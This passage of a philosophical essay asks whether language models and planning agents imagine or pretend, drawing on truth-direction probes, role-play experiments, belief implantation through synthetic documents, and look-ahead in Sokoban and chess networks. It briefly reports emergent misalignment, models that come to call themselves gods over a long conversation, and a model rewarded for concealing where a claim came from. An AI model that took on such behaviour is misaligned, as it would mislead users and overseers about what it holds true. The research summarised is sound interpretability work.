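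His reduction changes what the person is said to believe. *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining* (Chasid, 2025) explains that, on this account, a child who imagines that a glob of mud is a pie believes only that it is a pie *according to the game*. That belief is true and gives her no reason to eat the mud. Similarly, a reader who imagines that Bernie Sanders is President may be judging that he is President according to a novel. In other contexts, the same imagining could be a desire that he become President or a judgment that he could have.

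If Langland-Hassan is right, a network may have no marker of imagining. "According to the game, cup B is full" should have the same marker as any other truth and meet all four criteria for belief. A probe trained to detect imagining in stories might well fail on conditional reasoning because the underlying attitudes differ, but that failure would not be evidence against imagination.

It could be hard to tell a belief about the game from a separate attitude of pretending, since either way the network has to connect "cup B is full" with something that indicates the game. The two may differ in the steps of an inference. On the reductive view, each step should include the qualification: in the game A was full, in the game someone tipped it, so in the game it is empty. If pretending is a separate attitude, the content at each step is just "A is full" or "A is empty". Researchers could remove the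 information about the game partway through and see whether the model still works out what happens to the tea. If it does, the qualification was apparently not part of the premises, though they would have to check that the model had not already worked out the answer before the removal.

The reduction would also make it easier for a network to qualify as imagining. Langland-Hassan thinks that existing AI systems already show roughly how to build states like belief, but that it is much less clear how to build something that imagines. If imagining that Harry Potter studies at Hogwarts just is believing that he does in the books, a language model with beliefs about novels already has the main thing it needs to imagine. It might still need more than one isolated belief, since Langland-Hassan reserves the term "imagining" for "rich, elaborated cognition" about what is possible, fictional or pretended.

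### Chatting dice and a film seen twice

Chasid objects that some imaginings don't behave like beliefs about anything. Someone might find herself imagining, for no particular reason, that a pair of dice are chatting. The reductionist can't say she believes that the dice are chatting in a game or a story, because there isn't one. The most plausible remaining option is that she judges it possible for dice to chat. But judgments are correct or mistaken, respond to evidence, and conflict with contrary beliefs, and her passing thought seems to have none of these features. If asked, she might even say that dice can't possibly chat.

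Chasid's other main example is fiction that people return to. In the film *The Game*, a man appears to have killed his brother, but the brother turns out to be alive. Someone watching a second time knows that the brother survives, yet she can still imagine that he is dead and feel dismayed. So her imagining can't be a belief about what is true in the film. The reductionist could say instead that she believes the film is *presenting* the brother as dead at that point. Chasid replies that this belief wouldn't explain her dismay, since she doesn't wish the film were presenting something else.

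These objections are fairly persuasive for people, but they apply less clearly to language models. A model usually writes a story because someone asked for one, so if it imagines at all, the imagining is probably guided, and Chasid allows that the reduction may work for some cases of pretending and conditional reasoning. His reply about the film also depends on an emotional response, and it is at least unclear whether models have any. Researchers could approximate a second viewing by giving a model an early chapter of *The Lord of the Rings*, in which the wizard Saruman still seems good. A model that has learned the ending might represent him as good while it predicts the next page and still retain the information that he is evil in the book. That would count against the simple version of the reduction, but not against the version about what the book presents at that point.

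### When an imagining is a belief

Myers, in *Imaginative Beliefs*, argues that some imaginings are beliefs more directly. In one example, Madelyn pictures pouring leftover soup into a large container, where it fits comfortably. Her image depends on her evidence about the soup and the container, she can reason from it (perhaps inferring that the soup will splatter), and it leads her to pick up that container. Myers takes these to be the central functional roles of belief and concludes that the image is a belief. Langland-Hassan, in *Imaginative Attitudes*, also argues against too strong a division between mental imagery and attitudes like belief.

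This claim is about imagistic imagining. Myers holds that attitudinal imaginings can't be beliefs by definition, because the two attitudes have incompatible functional roles. Applied to a network, the claim means that an image-like representation could have every functional mark of a belief. Opponents say that Madelyn has two states, an image and a separate belief. Intervening on a network might distinguish the two views. If the image itself is the belief, then altering the pictured level of the soup should change which container the network chooses, even if researchers hold its non-imagistic beliefs about the soup fixed. If a separate belief guides the choice, altering the image alone should make no difference.

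Myers also helps clarify what voluntary control involves. Madelyn can picture the soup overflowing whenever she likes, but she can't decide to let that image guide her choice of container when her evidence indicates the soup will fit. Likewise, an instruction to imagine an overflow should be able to change what a network represents, but should not be enough to change which container the network picks for the actual soup.

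### Is supposing a kind of imagining?

A voter can suppose that a candidate wins the next election and work out the effects on the economy without picturing the victory party or feeling anything about it. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as imagining. Brian Weatherson says that suppositions are less detailed than imaginings. Richard Moran says that imagining tends to produce emotions and other mental states that supposing doesn't. Gendler points out that people resist imagining that a morally repugnant act is right, but can suppose it for the sake of argument. But Langland-Hassan, like Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, treats supposing as a form of attitudinal imagining. Currie and Ravenscroft add that it stays isolated from desire-like imaginings. Margherita Arcangeli considers it a third type of imagination, neither attitudinal nor imagistic.

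If supposing and imagining are the same attitude, a marker that researchers find when a model reasons from a premise should also appear when it writes fiction, and removing the marker should make it harder for the model to keep either one separate from its beliefs. If they are different attitudes, the markers may differ too. Weatherson's distinction would be the easiest to check. A model told to suppose that a candidate wins should represent the victory and its consequences, while one told to imagine it might also represent details that nobody mentioned, such as rain on election night. Gendler's distinction would be much harder to check. A model that refuses to write a story in which a cruel act is right might look like a person who can't bring herself to imagine it, but the refusal could equally be a result of developers training models to refuse some requests.

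## Do language models separate what they pretend from what they treat as true?

A child at Leslie's tea party can treat cup B as full in the game and as empty outside it. To find out whether a language model does anything similar, researchers need to tell from its activations what it treats as true. Most have used a truth direction, which is a direction in activation space that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

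### How far a truth direction reaches

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made the best-known case for truth directions in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024). They gave language models short true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and found that a single direction separated the activations for the two groups fairly well. One way to find this direction is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, as with the concept direction for fire. Directions found this way also worked on some subjects not used to calculate them. Other researchers pushed activations along similar directions and got more truthful answers, so models evidently use these directions to some extent.

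Later work suggests that truth directions generalize less widely than this. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions from correct and incorrect answers to science questions, high-school biology questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. In two small models the directions were nearly at right angles, with cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. The direction from the science questions still helped with related school subjects, but not with the misconceptions. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) describes the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, on which some truth directions are general and others are specific to particular subjects. A direction that separates true from false claims about cities may therefore fail on the claims in a story.

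### Why would a text predictor keep track of truth?

It isn't obvious why a network trained only to predict text would separate true statements from false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it does so because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax may go on to write that the Earth is flat.

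To test the idea, they trained a network with one layer on sequences of four tokens, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that has memorized the correct answers but ignores whether the first one was correct should give the correct second answer a probability of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

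where N is the number of possible answers. With ρ = 0.8 and N = 100, this is 0.802. A network that checks the first answer can do much better. If the first answer was wrong, the second must be random too, so its probability of being correct is only 0.01. If the first was correct, the figure is over 0.99.

The network checks a statement by subtraction, so the answer it has stored and the answer it has just read cancel if they match. In a simplified, invented example with three activations, the first two hold the result of this comparison and the third holds the network's prediction of what comes next. A true statement gives (0, 0, 1), one false statement gives (1, −1, 1) and another gives (−1, 1, 1). No linear probe can separate the true statement from the false ones, because it lies halfway between them. But the network then rescales every list of activations to length 1, as language models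 do at many points. The true statement stays at (0, 0, 1), while the false ones become (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) and (−0.58, 0.58, 0.58), so a probe can now separate them using only the third number. Rescaling also leaves the prediction stronger after a true statement, which makes the network more confident about the next answer.

In one trained version, the network memorized the answers within about 1,000 batches of training, but a linear probe could detect truth only after about 7,500 batches. Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect large models to use exactly this mechanism, but they found that Llama3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. After two false statements, it assigned the correct ending of a further statement a probability about 4.5 times lower than after true statements. Adding a truth direction to its activations raised that probability.

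If truth directions arise in this way, they may not show what a model is committed to. For the small network, the "true" answer is just the one that most often follows a given subject in the training data, and the network uses truth only to predict the rest of the sequence. A truth direction in a larger model might similarly track whether the text so far is of a reliable kind. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" could then score about the same along that direction as "Paris is the capital of France", since both give the answer most common in the training text.

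### Darwin and the aether

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses truth directions to study models playing ten real historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters from past eras. For each character, it compares 120 false claims that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with 120 false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. If role-play raised the truth readings of both sets equally, it would just be making the model less accurate. A rise only for the claims the character would have believed would suggest that the model had taken on the character's view of the world.

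The researchers induced the characters in four ways: describing the character in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), listing up to 32 facts about the character's life, training the model on 300 answers in the character's voice, or using a more thorough method called Open Character Training. Open Character Training starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview and trains the model to prefer answers that fit it. For comparison, the researchers also examined models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

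The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Truth readings are scaled so that 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for ordinary true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model would defend a claim by making it assert the claim and then telling it that many experts disagree. The last row covers a different set of false claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

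| | Change in truth reading | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 300 answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompts and lists of facts also changed what the model said but had little effect on its truth readings. The models trained on 300 answers defended 65% of the true claims the character would have accepted, 14% of the false claims the character believed, and 0.5% of the false claims the character would have rejected. They often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that in ordinary role-play "the model is playing a character it knows it is playing", whereas emergent misalignment changes how the model represents the facts.

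The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the model can say something in character without representing it as it represents a true statement. It doesn't show that the model represents the claim as part of a performance, since a lie might get the same reading. The probe was also less reliable on old scientific errors. After training on 300 answers, the character's false beliefs had an average reading of 0.43. Training had added only 0.05, so they started at around 0.38, more than a third of the way from false to true, before any role-play. A probe that partly measures how often people have written something would give readings like these. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track likelihood or coherence rather than belief.

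### When the reading flips

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, got a very different result with Gemma 3 27B. They asked it yes-or-no questions and read its activations at the word "Yes" or "No" to compare the factual answer with the false one along a direction in the activations. When they told the model it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers, the readings reversed too. The direction evidently tracked which answer was appropriate as well as which was factual. They therefore found a new direction using both ordinary and opposite-day examples, so that it would pick out the factual answer in either case.

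Even the improved direction flipped during longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it praised the power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end of each, it represented false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than the correct ones, while the readings for basic science questions hardly changed. When Lampinen and colleagues had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings shifted back and forth as the model took each side.

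Explicit stories had much less effect than the conversations. After the model wrote science fiction about a civilization inside the sun, its readings for questions about that civilization barely moved. The readings moved somewhat more when it wrote about a language model with its own name becoming conscious. This is among the best evidence that a model can separate fiction from fact, although the experiment covered only two stories and did not test whether the model also represented the civilization as existing in the story.

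It is not clear why role-play reversed the readings here when it hardly changed them for Darwin. The researchers used different models and read the activations at different positions, though Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the claims in the model's own turn. The topic of the questions may matter more. After a long conversation in which the model has played a god, a question about chakras is arguably still part of the game, just as "Is there tea in cup B?" would be at the tea party, so the flipped reading might indicate what is true in the game. The stable readings for science questions fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the conversation had changed only what the model treats as true about chakras.

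Feng and colleagues' probes, described earlier, still decoded what a passage said after an instruction to answer the opposite. Readings along Lampinen and colleagues' direction did flip, possibly because that direction tracks correctness while the probes decode the passage's content. The flips were stronger in larger versions of Gemma and nearly absent in the smallest, so a stable reading in a small model is weak evidence that the reading would be stable in a large one.

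### Claims that training makes a model believe

Pretending should look different from believing, and researchers can now implant beliefs in a model to compare the two. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to convince Llama 3.3 70B of false claims, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. One method used a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. Another trained Llama on 40,000 invented documents, including articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true.

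Both methods led the model to use the claim in tasks such as writing code for an oven. But when Slocum and colleagues told the model to rely on common sense, or had a second model argue against the claim, the prompted model often stopped asserting it. The trained model usually kept asserting it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model, though it was less consistent with blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

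Ordinary truth probes did not detect this difference. Whether the false claim was introduced by prompting or by training, the probes mostly classified it as true and the fact it replaced as false. So a probe can classify a claim as true, as it would a belief, even though the model will soon abandon that claim.

This seems to conflict with the finding that prompts to play Darwin hardly affect truth readings. But Slocum and colleagues' prompts presented a claim as true, while a prompt to play Darwin doesn't include the claim that there is an aether. Apparent evidence might move a model's truth readings more than an instruction to pretend does. That would fit the fact that people have more voluntary control over what they imagine than over what they believe. Testing this would require using both kinds of prompt with the same claims.

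Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on a smaller model to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, including true facts implanted in the same way. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted through invented documents. One such probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented the implanted claims a little like hypotheticals. But the probe also used features for how normal a text seems, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. The researchers suggest that the probe may have relied on these words, which need not indicate that the model disbelieved the claims.

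### Going along with a premise

Someone who supposes that cats are vegetarians should expect them to eat cabbage in the supposed situation but not in reality. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) tested this on language models by following a counterfactual premise with a sentence about either the supposed situation or the actual world. Switching to the actual world only slightly reduced most models' preference for words that fitted the premise. These models may have been responding mostly to word associations, such as the one between "vegetarians" and "cabbages". GPT-3 did somewhat better. The design is a good behavioural test of quarantining, but the models tested are too old for us to infer how well current ones would do.

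Truth directions also respond to premises. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that moving a premise along such a direction also moved the readings for related sentences. This looks like the beginning of inference from a supposition. However, irrelevant sentences also had a sizeable effect on the readings, which would not count as inference.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, compare believing a premise with going along with it. They gave Qwen3-8B false facts inside a tag in its system prompt, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. When the ordinary model went along with such a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. They then trained a version on documents about other facts, each document following a tag that stated its fact. After training on 10,000 facts,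 this version acted on unfamiliar facts without citing the prompt in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the ordinary model.

The two also differed internally. Using the Jacobian lens described earlier, Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the activations. In the ordinary model, these words showed up much more strongly with a false fact in the tag than with no fact at all. In the trained version, false facts looked much like true ones. One caution is that the researchers took the ordinary model's readings while it processed answers that the trained version had written. Those readings show that it registered the claim as false, not that it did so while going along with it. (Readings from the prompt alone were similar.)

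The ordinary model's tendency to cite the prompt resembles what Langland-Hassan's reduction would predict, since the model seems to register what is true according to the prompt. But a person with a separate attitude of pretending could say where the pretence came from too. Citing the prompt is also only evidence from the model's output. Sutradhar and Roger later rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, and they warn that this may have taught it to leave the tag out without changing what it believes.

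### Bikini Bottom and Norminsk

"The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is true in a cartoon but not of the real Pacific. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) collected fictional statements like this about places, medicines and word meanings for *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They also used true statements, false statements, and statements about things they had made up, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates.

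The researchers tested how a model's judgments about real facts changed when fictional or invented statements counted as true. In one version, they relabelled these statements as true and trained a new probe on the model's activations. In the other, they put 100 of the statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither. They measured instability as the share of facts originally classified as true that no longer were. If a model first accepts 200 facts and then stops accepting 90 of them, the rate is 45%.

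Across 21 models, invented statements generally caused more instability than fictional ones, especially in the version with prompts, where the rates often exceeded 50%. The probes give only indirect evidence about the models, because relabelling changes the probe but not the model's activations. The results from prompts are more like contagion. If a list of invented cities stops a model from accepting that Surat is in India, the list has affected what the model treats as true of the actual world. Ravfogel and colleagues' hypothesis would predict this, since a text that lists non-existent cities is probably an unreliable source on real ones.

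Dies and colleagues attribute the smaller effect of fiction to familiarity. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about Bikini Bottom and nothing about Norminsk. This may help the model distinguish the cartoon from real geography, but it doesn't require a general marker for fiction.

Language models have some information about which things are fictional. Sutradhar and Roger asked models to complete sentences such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is", and measured how much more probability the models assigned to "real" for 24 real things than for 24 fictional ones. Training a model to believe a single false fact damaged its ability to tell the two apart, while their own training method mostly preserved it. So implanting a belief can make a model worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones, even when they are unrelated to that belief. A test for pretence should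 check for similar damage, because a good pretence would leave this ability intact.

### Who would be pretending?

Suppose a model playing Darwin writes that the aether carries light. The character isn't pretending, because Darwin would have believed it. If anything is pretending, it must be whatever is playing him.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that we should understand chatbots' behaviour as role-play and avoid attributing human-like mental states to them. Lampinen and colleagues, who include Shanahan, favour this view of their own results. They point out that the readings flipped in much the same way whether the model had taken part in the conversation or the researchers had replayed one that another system wrote. Replaying a script seems less likely than a live conversation to cause a real change of mind.

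In a 2025 paper on what we talk to when we talk to language models, Chalmers discusses a distinction that Sturgeon and colleagues summarize as the difference between playing a role and realizing it. Someone who acts patiently for long enough, in every situation, arguably is patient. Similarly, a model that has realized a character would have the character's beliefs rather than pretend to have them. Open Character Training may bring models closer to realizing a character, since models trained this way defended most of their characters' false beliefs. Ordinary prompts and light training apparently produce something closer to acting.

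According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, a language model learns from its original training text to produce many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. The assistant that says there is no aether would then also be a character, and the truth readings that stay stable during role-play might belong to the assistant and not to the model behind it. We could describe the assistant as an actor playing Darwin. This description seems natural when a user asks an assistant for a story. It fits less well when two copies of a model argue and the readings change with each speaker, because those readings show no sign of a stable assistant's view.

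Mahadik and Skapars found evidence that activations carry information about what sort of character is speaking. In a small Llama model, one direction separated deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, from honest ones, such as a fact checker, and the default assistant fell close to the honest group. This information could help a network keep one character's claims apart from another's. The finding doesn't settle whether the model or the assistant is the one pretending, but researchers can test the processing without knowing which it is.

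### Which marks of pretence have researchers found?

The table compares these findings with the functional marks set out in the previous section.

| Mark | Evidence so far | Not tested in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the pretence apart from facts | Explicit stories and light role-play barely moved truth readings, but lists of invented statements disturbed judgments about real facts | Whether the same model also represents the claims as true within the story |
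| Drawing inferences from pretended claims | Moving a premise along a truth direction moves related sentences | Whether the conclusions stay inside the pretence |
| Starting and stopping on request | Readings swing as a model takes each side of an argument | Whether "stop pretending" fully restores the earlier readings |
| An internal marker of pretence | One probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios | Whether later processing depends on those features |
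| Not acting on the pretence in the actual world | None | Whether a model that writes about a cancelled meeting leaves the real one in the calendar |

The lack of a known marker matters most, because a truth direction alone can't distinguish a model that pretends there is tea in the cup from one that denies it or lies about it.

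## Do networks that try out actions internally imagine them?

Some artificial agents compute the results of actions they have not taken, as a chess player does when she works out the reply to a queen sacrifice before making it. These agents are useful test cases because they bear on both accounts of imagining. They predict states that no sensory input matches, as imagery requires, and they do not act as if the predicted events had already happened, which is part of what a non-committal attitude requires.

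### One rollout in DreamerV3

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent. It acts in a game or controls a simulated robot, receives rewards, and adjusts its weights to earn more of them. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples or a graded series of easier tasks. It has three networks. The world model predicts what would follow from an action, the critic estimates how much reward a state will eventually lead to, and the actor chooses actions.

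At each moment t, the world model has a memory, h_t, and a summary of the current scene, z_t. It updates the memory from the previous memory, scene and action:

h_t = f(h_t−1, z_t−1, a_t−1)

When an image arrives, an encoder computes z_t from the image and the memory. When there is no image, a predictor predicts z_t from the memory alone. Training brings this prediction closer to what the encoder computes from the actual image. The world model can therefore run without images by feeding each prediction back into the formula along with another action. A sequence of states predicted this way is called a rollout.

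To choose an action in the game, Dreamer encodes the current image and samples an action from the actor, without looking ahead. It runs its rollouts during training. Each rollout starts from a stored moment of earlier play and extends 16 steps, with the actor choosing the actions and the world model predicting the results.

An invented rollout of three steps shows how the actor learns from them. The agent is at a fork in a maze, and the critic values this state at 4.2. The actor goes left. The world model predicts rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and the critic values the final predicted state at 4. Dreamer then works backwards from the end:

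R_t = r_t + γR_t+1

Here r_t is the predicted reward and γ = 0.997 makes later rewards count slightly less. The third step is worth 1 + 0.997 × 4 = 4.988, the second is worth 0.997 × 4.988 = 4.973, and the first is worth 0.997 × 4.973 = 4.958. This is 0.76 more than the critic expected, so training makes the actor more likely to go left. In another rollout the actor goes right, all three rewards are 0, and the final state is worth 3. The first step is then worth 2.97, which is 1.23 less than expected, so the actor becomes less likely to go right. (The full formula also mixes in the critic's estimates for the states along the way.)

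A successor, Dreamer 4, relies on rollouts even more heavily. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, reports that Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, by training inside its world model.

### Consulting a rollout before acting

Dreamer's rollouts are more like mental practice than deliberation. Buckner says a system can learn offline from simulated experience, as people perhaps do in dreams or daydreams, or it can compare simulated futures and choose the action that leads to the best one. His example of comparing futures is an older design, the Imagination-Augmented Agent.

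In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) tested this design on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Before each move, the agent runs one rollout for every available action. Its world model predicts the next image pixel by pixel, then uses that image to predict another, usually for five steps. Another network condenses each rollout into a code. The agent chooses its move using these codes and the output of a separate pathway that receives only the actual image.

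The agent solved 85% of levels. A standard agent with no world model solved less than 60%, and a larger version solved 70%. Weber and colleagues also replaced the world model with one that returned the current image, keeping the rest of the design and the amount of computation the same. This agent did far worse, so the extra computation does not explain the gain. A version that predicted images but no rewards came close to the original after much longer training, so the predicted images were informative by themselves. In Mirage, by contrast, the visual tokens seemed to make little difference to the answers.

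### Who marks the rollout as hypothetical?

In *Can AI imagine?*, Stuart presents an optimist who counts DreamerV3 as imagining because it "entertains" possible moves and plays them out to find their value. Imagining in this sense needs no imagery. The description fits Dreamer's training reasonably well, but not how it chooses a move.

An opponent can object that the designers' code, not the network, makes these moves hypothetical. In Dreamer, the actor and critic receive the same kind of input, h and z, whether z came from an image or from a guess, with nothing to mark which. After the actor picks an action, the surrounding program sends it either to the game or to the world model. If the program sent an action from a rollout to the game by mistake, the agent would carry it out. So the program is what keeps Dreamer from acting on its rollouts.

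One reply is that people also depend on mechanisms they did not design. During the stage of sleep when most vivid dreams occur, the brain blocks signals to most muscles, so a person who dreams of running stays in bed. But dreamers often take what is happening to be real, so this comparison helps the optimist less than it seems to. It suggests that Dreamer's rollouts could be imagery without being pretence or supposition.

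The case that Imagination-Augmented Agents imagine is slightly stronger, because predicted and actual images reach the final stage by different routes and the network learns to use them differently. When Weber and colleagues gave the agent a poor world model, which duplicated some objects and lost others, it performed about as well as it did with a good one. They infer that it had learned to ignore the later, less reliable predictions. But the designers built the separate routes, so the network did not have to learn that some of its inputs were hypothetical.

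The objection also applies to systems that are not neural networks. In *Imagination-based Artificial Intelligence*, Gan (2026) describes systems that use internal simulations to identify affordances, the actions that an object or situation makes possible. Such a system might, for example, simulate whether a container would hold water. Gan reports that these systems perform about as well as deep learning systems and need less data. If engineers write the simulator and decide when it runs, it is even clearer that its results get their hypothetical status from the engineers.

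### Plans that nobody built in

The objection would be weaker if a network learned to look ahead without anyone giving it a world model or a planning procedure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in another Sokoban agent, trained only by reinforcement. Each layer of the network keeps a grid of activations with one position for each square of the 8-by-8 board. Before each move, the network updates these grids three times.

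Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five moves before acting.

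They then tried to change the agent's behavior in levels built with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the agent itself take the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with an average of 27.8% for random directions of similar size. It made the agent push a box along the long route in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%.

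The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples, such as one where it drops a blocked route for a longer one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explain how this could work, using a similar network. They found grids of activations, which they call path channels, that each stand for one direction. High activation at a square in the "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The network's weights extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At a wall, the activation becomes negative, and the same weights spread the negative values back along the path, erasing it. Removing what 59 path channels had stored from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

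No programmer specified which of this network's activations concern the future. The network learned to represent where the targets are in some channels and where boxes will go in others. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, it keeps the two pushes separate by storing the later one in one channel until the earlier one is over. So the objection that the designer supplies the separation does not apply to learned look-ahead, at least in this case.

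But representing a planned push may be intending it rather than imagining it, as when someone has decided to take the stairs. Paths that the network represents and then rejects are better candidates for imagining. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box. The representations of both routes were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both stayed active.

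This could still be a contest between two inclinations. A person can be torn between two biscuits without imagining eating either. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to estimates of how good each move is. The path that ends at a wall is a stronger case for imagination, because the network extends the path, reaches an obstacle, and drops the earlier steps because of it. This is at least a simple version of working out where a path would lead and rejecting it for that reason.

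### Winning lines that the network does not play

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested Leela Chess Zero's network without the search program that normally tries out sequences of moves. On its own, the network picks a move in a single pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4.

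The network has a list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced these, one square at a time, with activations from a slightly altered board. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A probe could also identify the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

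The Leela results are weaker evidence of unaided look-ahead than the Sokoban results, because an earlier version of Leela had used explicit search to produce the training data. The network still had to find its own way to reproduce the results of that search in one pass. The puzzles also involved only lines that the network went on to choose. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers several lines and handles information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

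Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer favoured the winning move but the network chose another. Using Jenner and colleagues' methods, they showed that the network still represented the winning line and that this representation still affected the probability of the winning move. Later layers overrode the winning move in favour of safer play, and pushing the activations away from safer play recovered the solution in 71.7% of these puzzles. The network represents a sequence of moves it does not play, which makes it harder to describe the representation as merely an intention. But the representation could also be an impulse that the network rejected.

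The evidence is thinner for language models. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims: that a model contains information about a possible future, that it computed that future step by step, and that the result guided its choice. Sion tried to decode where an option would have led if the model had chosen it. A probe planned in advance scored 0.020, while a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice scored 0.195. A later test, which controlled for simpler ways of working out the answer, gave 0.521, where guessing gives 0.5. These failures do not rule out that the models represent unchosen futures. Even a success would not have shown step-by-step simulation, because the prompt contains enough information to reconstruct the route.

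### Images, maps and conditionals

The predicted states in these systems differ a good deal in format.

| System | Picture-like layout? | Like what an observation would produce? | What keeps it apart from the actual situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination-Augmented Agents | Yes | Yes | Pathways that the designers built |
| DreamerV3 | Not evidently | Yes, through training | The program that runs the rollouts |
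| Sokoban networks without a world model | Yes | No | Channels that the network learned to use differently |
| Leela | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |

Dreamer's predicted states fit Nanay's definition of imagery fairly well. They resemble what the encoder would produce from an image, and the actor and critic use them as they use the results of perception. It is less clear that they are pictorial. A decoder can turn them into video, and Hafner and colleagues show 45 frames of a maze predicted from five, but a description can also contain enough information to draw a picture. The rollout doesn't need the decoder. Learning to reconstruct images accounts for much of Dreamer's performance, yet *MuDreamer* (2024) presents a variant that learns its world model without doing so.

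The Sokoban networks are nearly the reverse. Each position in the grid stands for a square, and the network's operations combine neighbouring positions, so the layout affects the processing. But the grid shows arrows, which the agent never sees on a board, so it is more like a route marked on a map than an image of the boxes in their new places. In Leela, each list of activations also belongs to one square, but many of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. For a head that connects squares by knight moves, two adjacent squares may be less closely related than two that are a knight's move apart.

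All these states can be right or wrong, so they have content at least in Chalmers's broad sense. "A box on this square will go right" is close to a proposition, and the position in the grid binds the direction to the square. A rollout in Dreamer has conditional content, such as "if the agent went left, this would follow." Training penalizes the world model for wrong predictions, so the model is committed to the conditional, though not to the agent's going left. On Langland-Hassan's reductive view, a belief about what would happen may be most of what imagining an action requires. If imagining is instead a separate attitude, the network would also have to treat "the agent goes left" as supposed, and in Dreamer only the surrounding program does that.

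## How could a test be run on a model's internals?

A laboratory could test both accounts of imagining on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, using the probes and interventions already described. The two experiments below are proposals and all their figures are invented, but the human studies and the work on confounds are real.

### Five frames for one proposition

The first experiment, for the attitudinal account, uses 100 pairs of propositions. Half of the pairs describe opposite states, such as "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is off". In the other half, the two propositions use the same words in a different order, such as "the clock is above the lamp" and "the lamp is above the clock", so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting a word.

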